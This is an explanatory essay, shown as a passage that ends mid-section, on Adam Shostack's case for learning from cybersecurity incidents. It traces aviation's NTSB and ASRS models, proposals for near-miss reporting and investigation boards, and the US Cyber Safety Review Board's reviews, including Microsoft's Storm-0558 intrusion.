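# Adam Shostack on learning from incidents, and what it means for investigating AI incidents

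## Shostack's argument and the aviation model behind it

Adam Shostack is a computer security engineer best known for his work on threat modeling, which means working out, while designers can still change a system, how it might fail or be attacked. He teaches it through four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? He runs a consultancy, Shostack + Associates. He wrote *The New School of Information Security* (2008) with Andrew Stewart, and in it they called on their field to learn more from breaches. He has continued to argue for this, and proposes that computer security copy the institutions through which aviation learns from crashes and near-crashes. Others have since made similar proposals for AI incidents.

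### Why security repeats its failures

The last of the four questions is hard to answer in a field where companies rarely disclose which of their defences failed. In *Learning Lessons from Aviation* (2021), Shostack complained that the same problems hit one organisation after another, year after year, and that the field blames the victims. It expects them to read dozens of standards, pick their own defences and then somehow hold off persistent attackers. Four years earlier, in *Learning from Near Misses*, he had attributed the failure to learn mainly to fear of lawsuits. He also claimed there that security is hard more because data about large systems is scarce than because adversaries are clever.

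Shostack objects to secrecy because it stops people from checking each other's reasoning. Knake, Shostack and Wheeler (2021) wrote that "secret knowledge is mysticism, not science or engineering" in *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, the report of a workshop on whether security should have its own accident investigators. They complained that various groups hold useful private data, draw different conclusions from it, and issue conflicting advice that outsiders have to take on trust. Nobody has the job of recording what happened, either. One of the three spent several days trying to establish some facts about Stuxnet, among the most famous pieces of malware, and had to piece them together from blogs, tweets and corporate reports, some of which survived only in an internet archive.

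In 2014, the American hardware chain Home Depot explained that criminals had entered its network with a vendor's username and password, acquired "elevated rights" and installed malware on its self-checkout machines. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University and Shostack's regular co-author on this subject, pointed out in his lecture slides *A Cyber NTSB* that this explanation left out details another company would need. He listed which vendor it was and whether it figured in other breaches, how the criminals got the elevated rights, and which parts of the network they could *not* reach and why.

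Shostack compared the Home Depot breach with a 2008 plane crash. Investigators of the crash could name a design flaw, a failed relay, a mechanic who misdiagnosed the fault and cleared the plane to fly, a phone call to the copilot, an extra person in the cockpit, a skipped checklist, wing slats in the wrong position, and a warning system that did not sound because it depended on the same relay. Without one or two of these contributing factors, the plane might well have taken off safely. Nobody outside Home Depot could write such a list for its breach.

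### The NTSB

The best-known source of such lists is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and some accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. Congress created it inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it from the department in 1974. The separation let it judge the department's safety rules without a conflict of interest, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2016). The agency is small, with about 420 staff when that report was published. The president appoints its five board members, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three may come from one party.

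The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the board, writes and enforces aviation rules, so investigators can treat the regulator's own conduct as a possible cause. They still need help from companies with a stake in the findings, because the manufacturer usually understands the aircraft better than anyone. Under the NTSB's party system, the lead investigator lets manufacturers, airlines and others supply experts to help establish the facts. NTSB staff alone do the analysis, though the parties may submit their own, and the Congressional Research Service saw a real risk that they would sway the result. Under Title 49 of the US Code, other government agencies may also join an investigation but may not take part in deciding the probable cause. The same title requires the NTSB to give up the lead to the FBI if the attorney general finds signs of an intentional crime, which makes the model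 awkward to apply to hacking.

Federal rules keep the NTSB's final reports from being used in lawsuits, so that a company can cooperate without helping to build a case against itself. In a 2018 paper for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, Paul Rosenzweig warned that this protection had eroded. He thought that investigators of computer incidents would need even more cooperation than crash investigators do, and so would have to offer stronger protection.

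The NTSB cannot make anyone act on its recommendations. Agencies in the Department of Transportation must respond to each one within 90 days, but they may refuse. The board ignores cost when it drafts recommendations, while the regulator usually has to consider it. Even so, the board had issued over 14,300 recommendations by 2016, and historically about 82 percent had led to changes it found acceptable, though some took years.

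In January 2025, a regional airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later, the NTSB largely blamed the FAA, which had let helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to keep them apart from airliners, and had failed to review data and act on recommendations to move the helicopters. The board made 33 recommendations to the FAA, and in September 2026 it called the agency's responses to 11 of them unacceptable (Shepardson, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, Reuters, 2026).

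The sharpest dispute concerned ADS-B In, equipment that shows a crew the positions other aircraft are broadcasting. The NTSB estimated that it could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision. The FAA had not agreed to require it. Its administrator had said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. "Unacceptable" covers slow action and inadequate substitutes as well as refusal, so some of the 11 may still be resolved. But the NTSB was still asking for action even though it had every advantage that Shostack envies, including public attention and 67 deaths to point to.

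### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The other institution Shostack draws on grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to tell TWA's pilots.

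The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976 to close that gap. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because NASA neither punishes pilots nor investigates accidents, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Anyone involved in aviation can report a safety problem. Pilots file most reports, but flight attendants, controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators also file them.

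The form has boxes to tick for details such as weather and phase of flight, and space for reporters to describe what happened in their own words. The system's designers cared most about this narrative. In *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a talk on cybersecurity, ASRS director Hooey (2021) cited co-founder Charles Billings's view that insight comes from careful study of the narratives, not from counting events. Two experts read every report within three days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter to ask for more information. The staff then cut off the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, post it back as proof of filing, and keep no copy. They also remove or blur by hand anything in the narrative that could identify a person or company. What remains can go into a public database. Speed matters because, as Knake and colleagues pointed out, a lawyer's subpoena cannot obtain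 details that ASRS no longer has.

ASRS reporters have limited legal protection. The FAA promises not to use a report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation against the pilot. A pilot who filed a report avoids the fine or licence suspension, but only if the violation was inadvertent and revealed no lack of competence, the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years, and the pilot filed the report within ten days. These protections don't prevent private lawsuits.

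It has been enough to get people to submit reports. In 2021, Knake and colleagues put the number at roughly 100,000 a year, and by April 2026 NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month.

### Twenty-five years of asking

*Computers at Risk* (1991), a National Research Council report, called for a repository of incident data and mentioned an incident reporting system run by the NTSB as one possible model for collecting it. People usually trace the idea of a "Cyber NTSB" to this report, though a Cyber NTSB would go further, as an independent body that investigates major computer incidents and publishes the lessons. The confusion between gathering reports and investigating accidents, which aviation assigns to separate bodies, therefore dates back to the 1991 report.

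People then repeated the call every few years. In 2006 Richard Bejtlich, a security practitioner, argued in TaoSecurity's *National Digital Security Board* that everyone can see a collapsed bridge and engineers can study it, while digital failures leave nothing in public view. He had asked his blog's readers to send him stories of their own security disasters and received none. Shostack and Stewart's book followed in 2008, and in 2012 Bellovin published a one-page article, *The Major Cyberincident Investigations Board*, in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

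By 2016 Bellovin and Shostack had become more interested in why nobody had built an incident repository than in the proposal itself. A presidential commission on cybersecurity had asked for public comments on what the country should do within a year or two and over ten years. *Why Don't We Have an Incident Repository?* (Shostack, 2016) gives the opening of their response. They recommended first studying what had stopped anyone from building a repository, then building one within ten years. They knew plenty of folklore about the obstacles but no rigorous account of them. Asking a commission for such a study is unusual, but it is consistent with the rest of Shostack's thinking, since it treats 25 years of inaction as a failure that somebody ought to investigate.

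### "That Was Close!"

The pair spent the next year looking at the rest of aviation's safety programmes, and their attention shifted from the NTSB to ASRS. Shostack's reason was that other models might suit security's needs and constraints better. Bellovin (2017) wrote in *Voluntary Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* that he was on record as wanting a government board, but that it wasn't going to happen in the deregulatory politics of the day and a voluntary system might.

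Adam Shostack and Steven Bellovin wrote *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"* with Jonathan Bair, Andrew Manley and Blake Reid of the University of Colorado Law School, and they circulated a draft in December 2017. In the draft's abstract, they conceded that mandatory reports and investigations would yield better data and make firms bear more of the costs that their weak security imposes on other people, but argued that such a regime would be hard to set up and might cost more than it was worth. They preferred a voluntary scheme modelled on ASRS, in which organisations would report to a neutral party and both researchers and industry could use the resulting database. In the published version (Bair, Bellovin and colleagues, 2018), they named it the Cyber Safety Reporting System.

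The draft covered successful hacks but focused on near misses. A near miss here is an event in which at least one safeguard failed and another prevented the bad outcome. One of the paper's examples, according to *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026), is an employee who clicks a link in a fraudulent email after someone has taken the linked site down.

Near misses are easier to report than breaches, for several reasons. Bellovin's first was anonymity. Many planes land at O'Hare on a given day, so a report of a close call there does little to identify the flight, whereas a company that describes the theft of 145 million people's records has effectively identified itself (he was alluding to the 2017 breach at Equifax, the credit bureau). A report that somebody tried to exploit the same vulnerability could come from almost any company. If the attack failed, there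 is also much less to sue over. Knake and colleagues added that the victim can show that its defences worked, and that the report reveals less to attackers because they already know they may have been caught. A near miss also shows which defence held, information that a breach report often lacks.

The reward in the paper's title is harder to specify. Bellovin's later slides give the fullest list of what companies would need: leniency from regulators towards those that report voluntarily, no sanctions from the Federal Trade Commission (which pursues companies over lax data security), and the agreement of the state attorneys-general. He wrote only a question about civil liability. The analogy with ASRS is weakest here. An ASRS reporter is an individual worried about a licence, and the agency that could suspend it is the one offering leniency. A company reporting to the proposed system would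 be worried about several regulators, fifty states and any number of private plaintiffs, and no single body can promise leniency on behalf of them all. Focusing on near misses reduces that problem, because there is less harm to punish, but does not remove it.

The best illustration of what the system might have caught is a later attack, in 2020, on users of a network management product made by SolarWinds. Attackers put malicious code into the product's updates and used them to get into government agencies and companies across the United States. One intended victim, the security firm Palo Alto Networks, stopped the intrusion when its own product detected suspicious behaviour. The firm traced the problem to its SolarWinds server but did not go on to find out how the server had been compromised, so it did not discover that the same thing was happening to many others. It described the incident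 on its blog in December, after the campaign had become public.

Knake and colleagues credited the firm's defences and said only that wider sharing or a deeper investigation might have exposed the campaign sooner. They were right to be cautious, because a single report of a misbehaving server would have needed a reader who could connect it with others, and ASRS analysts draw on decades of experience in flying or air traffic control to make such connections. Still, the case closely resembles that of the United crew in 1974. Both the firm and the crew survived a hazard, understood part of it, and had no established way to warn whoever would face it next.

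Deciding what counts as a near miss has proved harder than the examples suggest. In a draft of *Doing Science with Near Misses*, Shostack asked readers to try out a reporting form and send him definitions. Eight years later, van Steen and colleagues found that the term still lacked a clear definition in cybersecurity. They proposed sorting cases by whether a person or a system prevented the harm, and whether they did so by acting or by failing to act. One of their cases is the 2016 raid on Bangladesh's central bank, in which a Deutsche Bank employee saved some $850 million by querying a payment to a misspelt "fandation". The thieves had already got away with other payments, so Bangladesh Bank would be unlikely to call the raid a near miss, and the people running a system that accepts only near misses would have to decide whether to take the report.

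### What a rising count means

An increase in incident reports can mean that the danger is growing or that people have become more willing to report it, and the total alone doesn't show which. When the *New York Times* reported that close calls between airliners were far more common than the public knew, it noted that such events in the ASRS database had more than doubled in a decade, and that the cause could be worsening safety or simply more reporting. NASA called the surge in reports in 2023 a sign of "a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. But the 52 percent rise NASA cited was measured from 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced air traffic.

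In *Airline Close Calls*, Shostack welcomed the newspaper's story. He pointed out that outsiders could do the analysis because ASRS releases its reports, and he thought cybersecurity should adopt the same practice. He took the danger seriously and blamed much of it on a shortage of air traffic controllers that had been visible for forty years. As for the number of near misses, he said he would rather see them reported than covered up, because hiding them makes them harder to fix.

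That is a good reason to collect reports, but it doesn't establish what the number of reports means. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that ASRS does not check whether reports are true, and Billings had warned against relying on totals. "That Was Close!" also supports learning from individual cases, but the draft's stated aim was an aggregated data set that would reveal trends, which voluntary reports are least suited to do. An aviation analyst can at least divide the reports by the number of flights. Nobody has a comparable figure for attempted intrusions, so reports of near misses to a new Cyber Safety Reporting System would probably rise steeply over its first few years, whether or not anyone was becoming less safe.

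## The 2021 Belfer Center report: how a cyber investigation board would work

A near-miss system would gather short accounts from many organisations, but it would not investigate any single serious breach in depth. In 2021 Shostack returned to that kind of investigation with Rob Knake, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center who had already proposed a Cyber NTSB as part of a federal insurance scheme. From March to June they ran an online workshop of over 70 experts, funded mainly by the National Science Foundation. The speakers included a former chair of the NTSB and the director of ASRS. Tarah Wheeler, also at Belfer, helped them draft *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, which came out in November.

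Their original task was to draw up a research agenda. In May, while the workshop was still running, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), so the three added advice for the board and for Congress. The report contains 24 findings and more than 50 research questions. Shostack called it almost certainly the fullest investigation of the idea, though the most significant earlier effort, from a 2014 workshop, was only two pages long.

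In the executive summary, Knake and colleagues called a Cyber NTSB necessary. Later, however, they described much of the report as only "moderately supportive" of review boards, because they expected the benefits to exceed the costs but had no figures for either. They also stressed that the participants had not reached a consensus and that the three of them alone were responsible for the content.

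Participants in 2021 thought the field's problem was a lack of narrative, meaning accounts of why incidents happened. The 2014 workshop had instead blamed a lack of reliable data about incidents. Companies already share plenty of raw data, such as malware samples and the internet addresses that attackers use, but nobody tries to find out why most incidents happened.

### Finding and choosing cases

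Most breaches happen out of public view, so a board would first have to learn that one had occurred. Electricity companies, defence contractors, telephone carriers and health providers must already report some incidents to the government, and the board might get access to those reports. But Knake and colleagues found large gaps in reporting. Most thefts of intellectual property never become public, and security professionals widely believe that companies avoid reporting even when the law requires it. Congress had already given legal protection to companies that share information, but this had little effect on disclosure. Knake and colleagues thought more protection would help only if companies had to report to get it.

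They also suggested a hotline for employees, through which a board could hear from people like Ian Thornton-Trump before a disaster as well as after one. Thornton-Trump had warned SolarWinds in a 23-page presentation that its survival depended on a commitment to security.

The board would then have far too many cases. Organisations reported 41,502 breaches to European authorities in the second half of 2018, and Knake and colleagues guessed that similar rules would produce a similar number in the United States. One threshold they suggested, a loss of $20 million, would give roughly 50 investigations in five years, or about one for every 8,000 breaches at the European rate of reporting.

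Their other possible triggers were a death, disruption to critical infrastructure, and the exposure of 10 million people's personal information. They knew that such thresholds would miss some incidents worth investigating. In 2020 attackers obtained the records of 40,000 psychotherapy patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish company, leaked the session notes of 300 of them and held others' for ransom. The breach affected relatively few people, but the three thought it could deserve a board's attention.

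### Getting the facts

In "That Was Close!" Shostack and his co-authors had settled for a voluntary scheme. For full investigations, he and his new co-authors did not think voluntary cooperation would be enough. They thought a board might learn something about SolarWinds by asking, because the incident was so prominent, but they expected reviews of other incidents to be nearly impossible unless companies had to cooperate. The NTSB can subpoena documents and compel witnesses to testify, though it mostly relies on the aviation industry's shared interest in safety.

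The CSRB would have no such power. Knake and colleagues therefore advised it to start with the government's own failures over SolarWinds, since the president's officials could make federal agencies answer. They hoped it could also use existing regulators' authority. They asked Congress to grant investigative powers sector by sector and, as in aviation, to keep the investigators separate from the regulators.

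Subpoena power is of limited use if investigators never wrote down their findings. Companies often investigate breaches through law firms, hoping to keep the findings out of court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on over sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others, reports that lawyers often tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements to the client, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report at all. A board that arrived months later would have to rely heavily on people's memories. The prospect of a subpoena might also make companies write down less. Knake and colleagues had listed that possibility among their research questions but did not answer it.

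The report proposes that the board copy the NTSB's party system for establishing the facts. Under NTSB rules, only people with relevant technical expertise can represent a party, not lawyers or insurance investigators. The parties to an air crash investigation might be an airline, an airport and a pilots' union. In the SolarWinds campaign, attackers broke into about nine federal agencies and a hundred companies, and affected thousands more organizations. The report acknowledges that even those broken into might be too many for the party system, but gives no rule for choosing among them. It also leaves open what a board could expect of the people who write open-source software, which companies build into their products.

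### How long to take, and what to publish

The executive order gave the CSRB 90 days from its creation to report on SolarWinds, while NTSB reports can take years. Knake and colleagues thought that fast and slow inquiries were useful for different things. Investigators can quickly publish the technical traces an attacker leaves, so that other defenders can search for them. With more time, they can describe the attacker's methods. Only a slow inquiry can establish which defences worked, which failed, and whether a product's design or default settings contributed. Manufacturers and standards bodies need those findings.

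The three wrote that the broad kinds of attack seem to change quite slowly, though people often object that the field moves too fast for such a board. They rarely saw anyone quantify that objection, except by counting devices or attacks. They wanted the board to release preliminary findings early and correct them in the final report.

The Belfer Center report estimated that investigating a major incident within one company's network might take as many as a dozen forensics experts several months. Ten such investigations a year, the rate implied by the $20 million threshold, would keep several dozen specialists busy full time.

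Participants disagreed widely about whether a board should publish its analysis by default or keep it confidential. Secrecy can delay the lessons from an incident. When attackers broke into RSA, a maker of login devices, in 2011, the company missed several chances to stop them. Journalists could report this only a decade later, after non-disclosure agreements expired. Knake and colleagues favoured wide publication, with classified appendices where necessary.

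The report gives the example of a victim with a "flat" network, which has no internal barriers, so financial or customer data is within reach from anywhere inside. According to the report, a board should mention the flat network, since an attacker would quickly discover it anyway. The report takes the same view where a whole industry has copied the design. That is less convincing, because attackers could then learn from the board's report which other companies to try.

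### Contributing factors and the "5 whys"

Security investigators usually look for a root cause, as they are told to by the US Department of Defense and the Center for Internet Security, which publishes a widely used list of defences. Aviation has removed most single points of failure, so a crash rarely has a single cause, and air crash investigators list contributing factors instead. Knake and colleagues wanted a cyber board to do the same. Those factors could include a badly designed product, an unclear regulation, or a security tool that failed to detect what its maker had advertised it would. They complained that people in the field avoid naming security tools' failures.

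Participants disagreed about whether investigators should consider defences that the victim never had. Those opposed feared that this would allow speculation and weaken an inquiry's claim to be factual.

The three also wanted investigators to study human factors but distrust "human error" as an explanation. In May 2021 an engineer at Salesforce, a business software company, pushed out a change that caused a widespread outage. An executive said the company did not understand why the employee had deployed it globally. Knake and colleagues pointed out that the company's published root cause analysis did not explain this either, although it was the obvious next question. The engineer might have been under pressure from above or following the way people there usually worked. Similarly, someone who processes invoices has to open documents from strangers all day. Before blaming that person for opening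 a malicious one, an investigator should ask whether the employer had provided a safe way to do the job.

One technique for looking beyond the individual is the "5 whys", which means asking why repeatedly and judging when to stop. The report's example starts with a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for. This can let an attacker take control.

- Why did it happen? Adam wrote a bad line of code.
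- Why? It is hard to use strncpy, a function for copying text in the programming language C.
- Why not remove the function? There is an awful lot of it.
- Why can't we do it anyway?

The example ends with that question. By then the inquiry has moved from one programmer's mistake to a decision about how much old code a company is willing to replace, which its managers can act on.

A participant objected that every such chain would end with the advice to rewrite the program in a safer language. The three agreed that this would be about as useful as telling pilots not to fly in snow. The NTSB might instead fault a pilot for flying in poor visibility without the right qualification, and ASRS has published guidance on de-icing. Each chain also follows only one line of inquiry, so investigators would have to start new ones to learn why testing had missed the overflow or why nobody noticed the attacker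 afterwards. Knake and colleagues recommended using the method as a guide rather than a constraint.

### What FireEye found

FireEye, a security firm, uncovered the SolarWinds campaign by investigating a failed attempt to add a device to its multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. According to its chief executive, over 100 employees worked on the investigation virtually around the clock for weeks. They discovered that attackers had deeply compromised the firm, and then that the intrusion was part of a much larger espionage campaign. Palo Alto Networks had stopped an intrusion into its own systems but had not investigated as far.

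But FireEye concentrated on how the attackers got in. It did not publicly explain why its other tools had failed to detect them, and Knake and colleagues noted that it had an interest in limiting what it told the public and its competitors. They suggested that the CSRB or another board could continue the investigation.

The case supports their argument that in-house inquiries are no substitute for independent ones. It also shows a problem with their plan, because no threshold based on losses would have triggered an investigation of a failed attempt to register a device. Only the company could have started that inquiry, and few other companies would have had the staff for it. The three did not know what a client would have paid for the work, or how often such persistence finds anything.

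### Blame and learning

Commercial interest and fear of blame are both reasons to withhold facts. At the workshop, the lawyers thought mostly about lawsuits and fines, while the engineers thought mostly about learning from mistakes. One of the organisers drew up a table of the ways to investigate a failure. Courts investigate very deeply, but their aim is to establish fault. A company's own "blameless retrospective" is meant to find facts, but it is shallow and the company controls it. The NTSB's inquiries are deep, independent and focused on learning.

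No participant offered a system that both assigns blame and supports learning. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission came up as a possible model while the three were writing, but they could not say how to adapt it to security. They concluded that anyone designing a system has to choose between blame and learning, and should be open about the choice. But they also told lawmakers to balance protecting companies from liability against letting courts and regulators hold them to account.

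These positions are compatible if one body does the learning and others assign the blame, as happens in aviation. Knake and colleagues did not work out how much of the first body's findings the others may use, which is the difficult part. They did show why an informal promise of leniency is not enough. In June 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, wrote to firms that the SolarWinds breach might have affected. Unnamed sources told Reuters that firms which disclosed details would not face enforcement over certain past failures. Knake and colleagues doubted that any lawyer would recommend full candour because of an anonymous quote.

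Schwarcz and colleagues later made a more specific proposal. The law would keep material from the response to an incident confidential, whether or not a lawyer had commissioned it, but would require the company to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Engineers could then write frankly, and courts and regulators would still have evidence for judging the company. This comes closest to the system that nobody at the workshop could supply, though much would depend on what the law required companies to disclose.

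### Objections

The most familiar objection is that security has intelligent adversaries, who hide, delete evidence and may read the board's reports. They also make it harder to say what would have prevented a breach, since an attacker who met one more barrier might have found another way in. Knake and colleagues replied that many attackers still exploit published flaws that have patches, and that people in finance learn even though their adversaries may read the research. This is a good argument for publishing lessons about ordinary attacks, but it doesn't settle how quickly the most capable attackers would react to a published report, a question Knake and colleagues left to research. They also did not know whether attackers who meet a better defence adapt to it or move on to someone else.

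Some senior people from the technology industry told the workshop that they already knew what causes major incidents and how to prevent them. Another participant asked why there were then so many different security standards. The best reply came up in a discussion of a peer-reviewed paper on the root causes of five breaches. A participant who had been an expert witness in lawsuits over one of the breaches said that the paper was wrong and that the facts of the case were not public. Outsiders cannot check that claim either, which supports the case for a board.

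Even where the remedy is well known, somebody needs to find out why companies don't apply it. In June 2021 the White House was still urging them to back up their data and test the backups. Installing patches can be risky and take longer than expected, even though it sounds simple. The NTSB set a precedent in the early 1990s, when it investigated why aviation safety had stopped improving as fast as before. This part of the reply doesn't depend on further research, and it means a board would have useful work even if the sceptics are right about causes.

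One participant argued that the people who made and fixed a mistake are often best placed to analyse it. The three answered that some companies never do the analysis, others do it badly or rush through it as a formality, and people close to a mistake bring biases and office politics to the work. These worries are reasonable, but the three had no data on how common the problems are, and they listed the frequency and effect of in-house reviews as subjects for research.

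Knake and colleagues had least to say about regulation. The FAA can take away a pilot's licence, airlines are wary of crossing it, and pilots risk their own lives when something goes wrong. Most of the software industry faces nothing comparable. They acknowledged this and called for more research on how to investigate without such a regulator. The gap is serious because the cooperation they admired in aviation may depend on those conditions, and a subpoena can force a company to hand over documents without making it willing to help.

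### The 2022 manual

The NTSB has a public manual for its major investigations, and Knake and colleagues had urged the CSRB to write one too. Shostack and Wheeler then wrote their own guide with Victoria Ontiveros, a researcher on the 2021 project. *How to Stand Up a Major Cyber Incident Investigations Board* (Ontiveros, Wheeler and Shostack, 2022) is for cities, hospitals, utilities, universities, think tanks and anyone else who might want an independent review. Shostack explained in *Major Cyber Incidents Investigations* that they had taken the name from Bellovin's work to avoid confusion with the CSRB. Ontiveros and Wheeler presented the manual as a way to build a shared history of major incidents in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, *No One Is Entitled to Their Own Facts Except in Cybersecurity*.

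The manual divides an investigation into three stages: opening, technical investigation and board review. At the end, the board delivers a report with the sequence of events, the contributing factors and recommendations for security practice. Ontiveros and colleagues explain the trade-offs in designing a board and the consequences of each choice. Because a crisis often prompts an investigation, they also advise people who have to set up a board during one.

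The manual's main addition to the 2021 report is that organizations can set up boards without waiting for Congress. A hospital could set one up before it suffers an attack and agree to open its records, but the hospital would then be choosing its own investigators. A think tank could choose them independently, but it would have no subpoena power if the hospital refused to share its records.

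## The Cyber Safety Review Board: what happened when the United States tried it

The federal government's own board was already working on its first review when the manual came out in June 2022. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, had set it up that February under President Biden's 2021 Executive Order 14028. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025), Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the order and later sat on the board, described the board as loosely modelled on the NTSB.

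### How it differed from the NTSB

Rob Joyce (2022), a member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, wrote in *Inagural CSRB Study* that half of the members were senior officials and half were experts from the private sector. According to the board's *CSRB Review*, Robert Silvers, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, was the chair, and Heather Adkins, a vice president at Google, was the first deputy chair. The board sent its recommendations to the secretary through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department responsible for cyber defence.

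The board was also tiny. *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* (Wheeler and Shostack, 2023) compared the board's staff and budget with the NTSB's. *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (Hamin and Han, 2024) contrasted the board's part-time members with the NTSB's full-time ones.

| | NTSB | CSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Presidential order |
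| Place in government | Independent since 1974 | Inside the Department of Homeland Security |
| Members | Five, full-time | Volunteers who kept their day jobs |
| Staff in 2023 | About 400 | About 5 |
| Budget in 2023 | $153 million | $2.8 million |
| Getting evidence | Subpoenas, though it mostly relies on cooperation | Voluntary cooperation only |
| Choosing cases | Every civil aviation accident, and some others | "Significant" incidents, with little guidance on which |
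| Recommendations | Transportation agencies must reply within 90 days | No duty to reply |

The CSRB's mixed membership departed significantly from aviation practice, because people from the industry did the analysis. The NTSB's party system keeps company experts out of that work. CSRB members stepped aside when they had a conflict of interest.

### Ten questions, and three to ignore

In June 2021, Bellovin and Shostack welcomed the order in an article, *Finally! A Cybersecurity Safety Review Board*. By December there was still no board, and Shostack, Wheeler and Ontiveros published *The urgent need to stand up a cybersecurity review board*. Both are on the reading list in Shostack's *Lesson-learning workstream*.

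Six days after the board's launch, Bellovin, Shostack and Wheeler (2022) published *Ten Questions We Hope the Cyber Safety Review Board Answers*. They first asked what had happened, and wanted two timelines, one of the events and one of when each fact became public. They also asked why defenders had missed the attack. Perhaps no tool could have found it, or the tool failed, was too expensive to deploy, or raised so many alerts that nobody followed up on the right one.

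They then asked how defenders caught the attackers, whether sharing information had helped, whether logs went back far enough, what subtler traces the attackers had left, and what the victims who recovered fastest had in common. Finally, they asked for lessons, any common advice that the events contradicted, and earlier attacks that could have served as a warning.

They advised the board to ignore who launched an attack, why, and what it cost the attacker. Answering those questions takes different skills and often secret intelligence, which would make it harder to publish a full report. If attackers got in with a stolen password because the victim required no second proof of identity, a defender can act on that without knowing which country the attackers were working for.

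### Log4j instead of SolarWinds

The executive order required the board to start with SolarWinds, but the board announced that it would first review Log4j, a free, open-source library built into many other programs. A series of serious flaws in Log4j had become public in December 2021.

The board never reviewed SolarWinds. Wheeler and Shostack thought this was because many policymakers in Washington believed the intelligence agencies already knew everything that mattered about it. The agencies had asked policymakers to trust them on this, and said that naming those responsible would harm their sources and methods. Wheeler and Shostack also saw a reluctance to blame a single vendor. In 2023 the journalist Kim Zetter reported that the Justice Department had detected the intrusion six months earlier than anyone had disclosed, so there was evidently more for the public to learn.

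The board published its Log4j review in July 2022 and called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability", as SiliconANGLE reported in *DHS review board declares Log4j an 'endemic vulnerability'* (2022). Greene expects the flaw to persist for a generation or more. Lanterman (2022), writing for Minnesota lawyers, liked that the board looked for lessons, including what went right, and did not set out to assign blame. Uren (2022), in *Srsly Risky Biz*, praised the review as excellent and in-depth but thought the breadth of its recommendations showed how much work remained.

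For its second review, the board studied Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into major companies using simple methods. It recommended login methods that resist phishing and better security at phone companies. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and Tarah Wheeler were unimpressed by both reviews. In *On the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), they reduced the advice to patching faster and not sending login codes by text message, and said nobody needed an investigation to learn that. An inquiry into why companies still don't do these things would have been more useful. Greene thought the board should not have taken on Lapsus$ because it was a group and not an incident, industry already knew it well, and the government had no special insight to add.

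### The Microsoft review

The third review examined a single intrusion, and Microsoft held much of the evidence. In May and June 2023, a group that investigators have linked to China (Microsoft calls it Storm-0558) broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and over 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

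When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and could use it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens meant it also worked for organisations' accounts. The group could therefore get into essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

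The board found out why such an old key was still valid. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed doing so. The company replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped entirely in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had automated replacement for business customers' keys but not for consumer keys, and it had no system to alert staff that a key was getting old.

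The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert that the department's own staff had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department had no such licence, so it could not see what the intruders had done before Microsoft switched the log on. The review therefore has good answers to two of the ten questions: how defenders caught the attackers, and whether the defenders had the logs they needed.

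The board also considered defences that Microsoft never had. Participants in the 2021 workshop had disagreed about whether to do this. The board avoided much of the risk of speculation by interviewing other large cloud providers, which already used controls that Microsoft lacked.

#### The corrected blog post

By the end of the review, nobody had established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, one of which involved a quantum computer able to break encryption. In September 2023 it published the explanation it called most probable. In that account, a system crash in April 2021 produced a crash dump, a file recording what was in a program's memory, and the file wrongly included the key. Someone then moved the file to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's compromised account.

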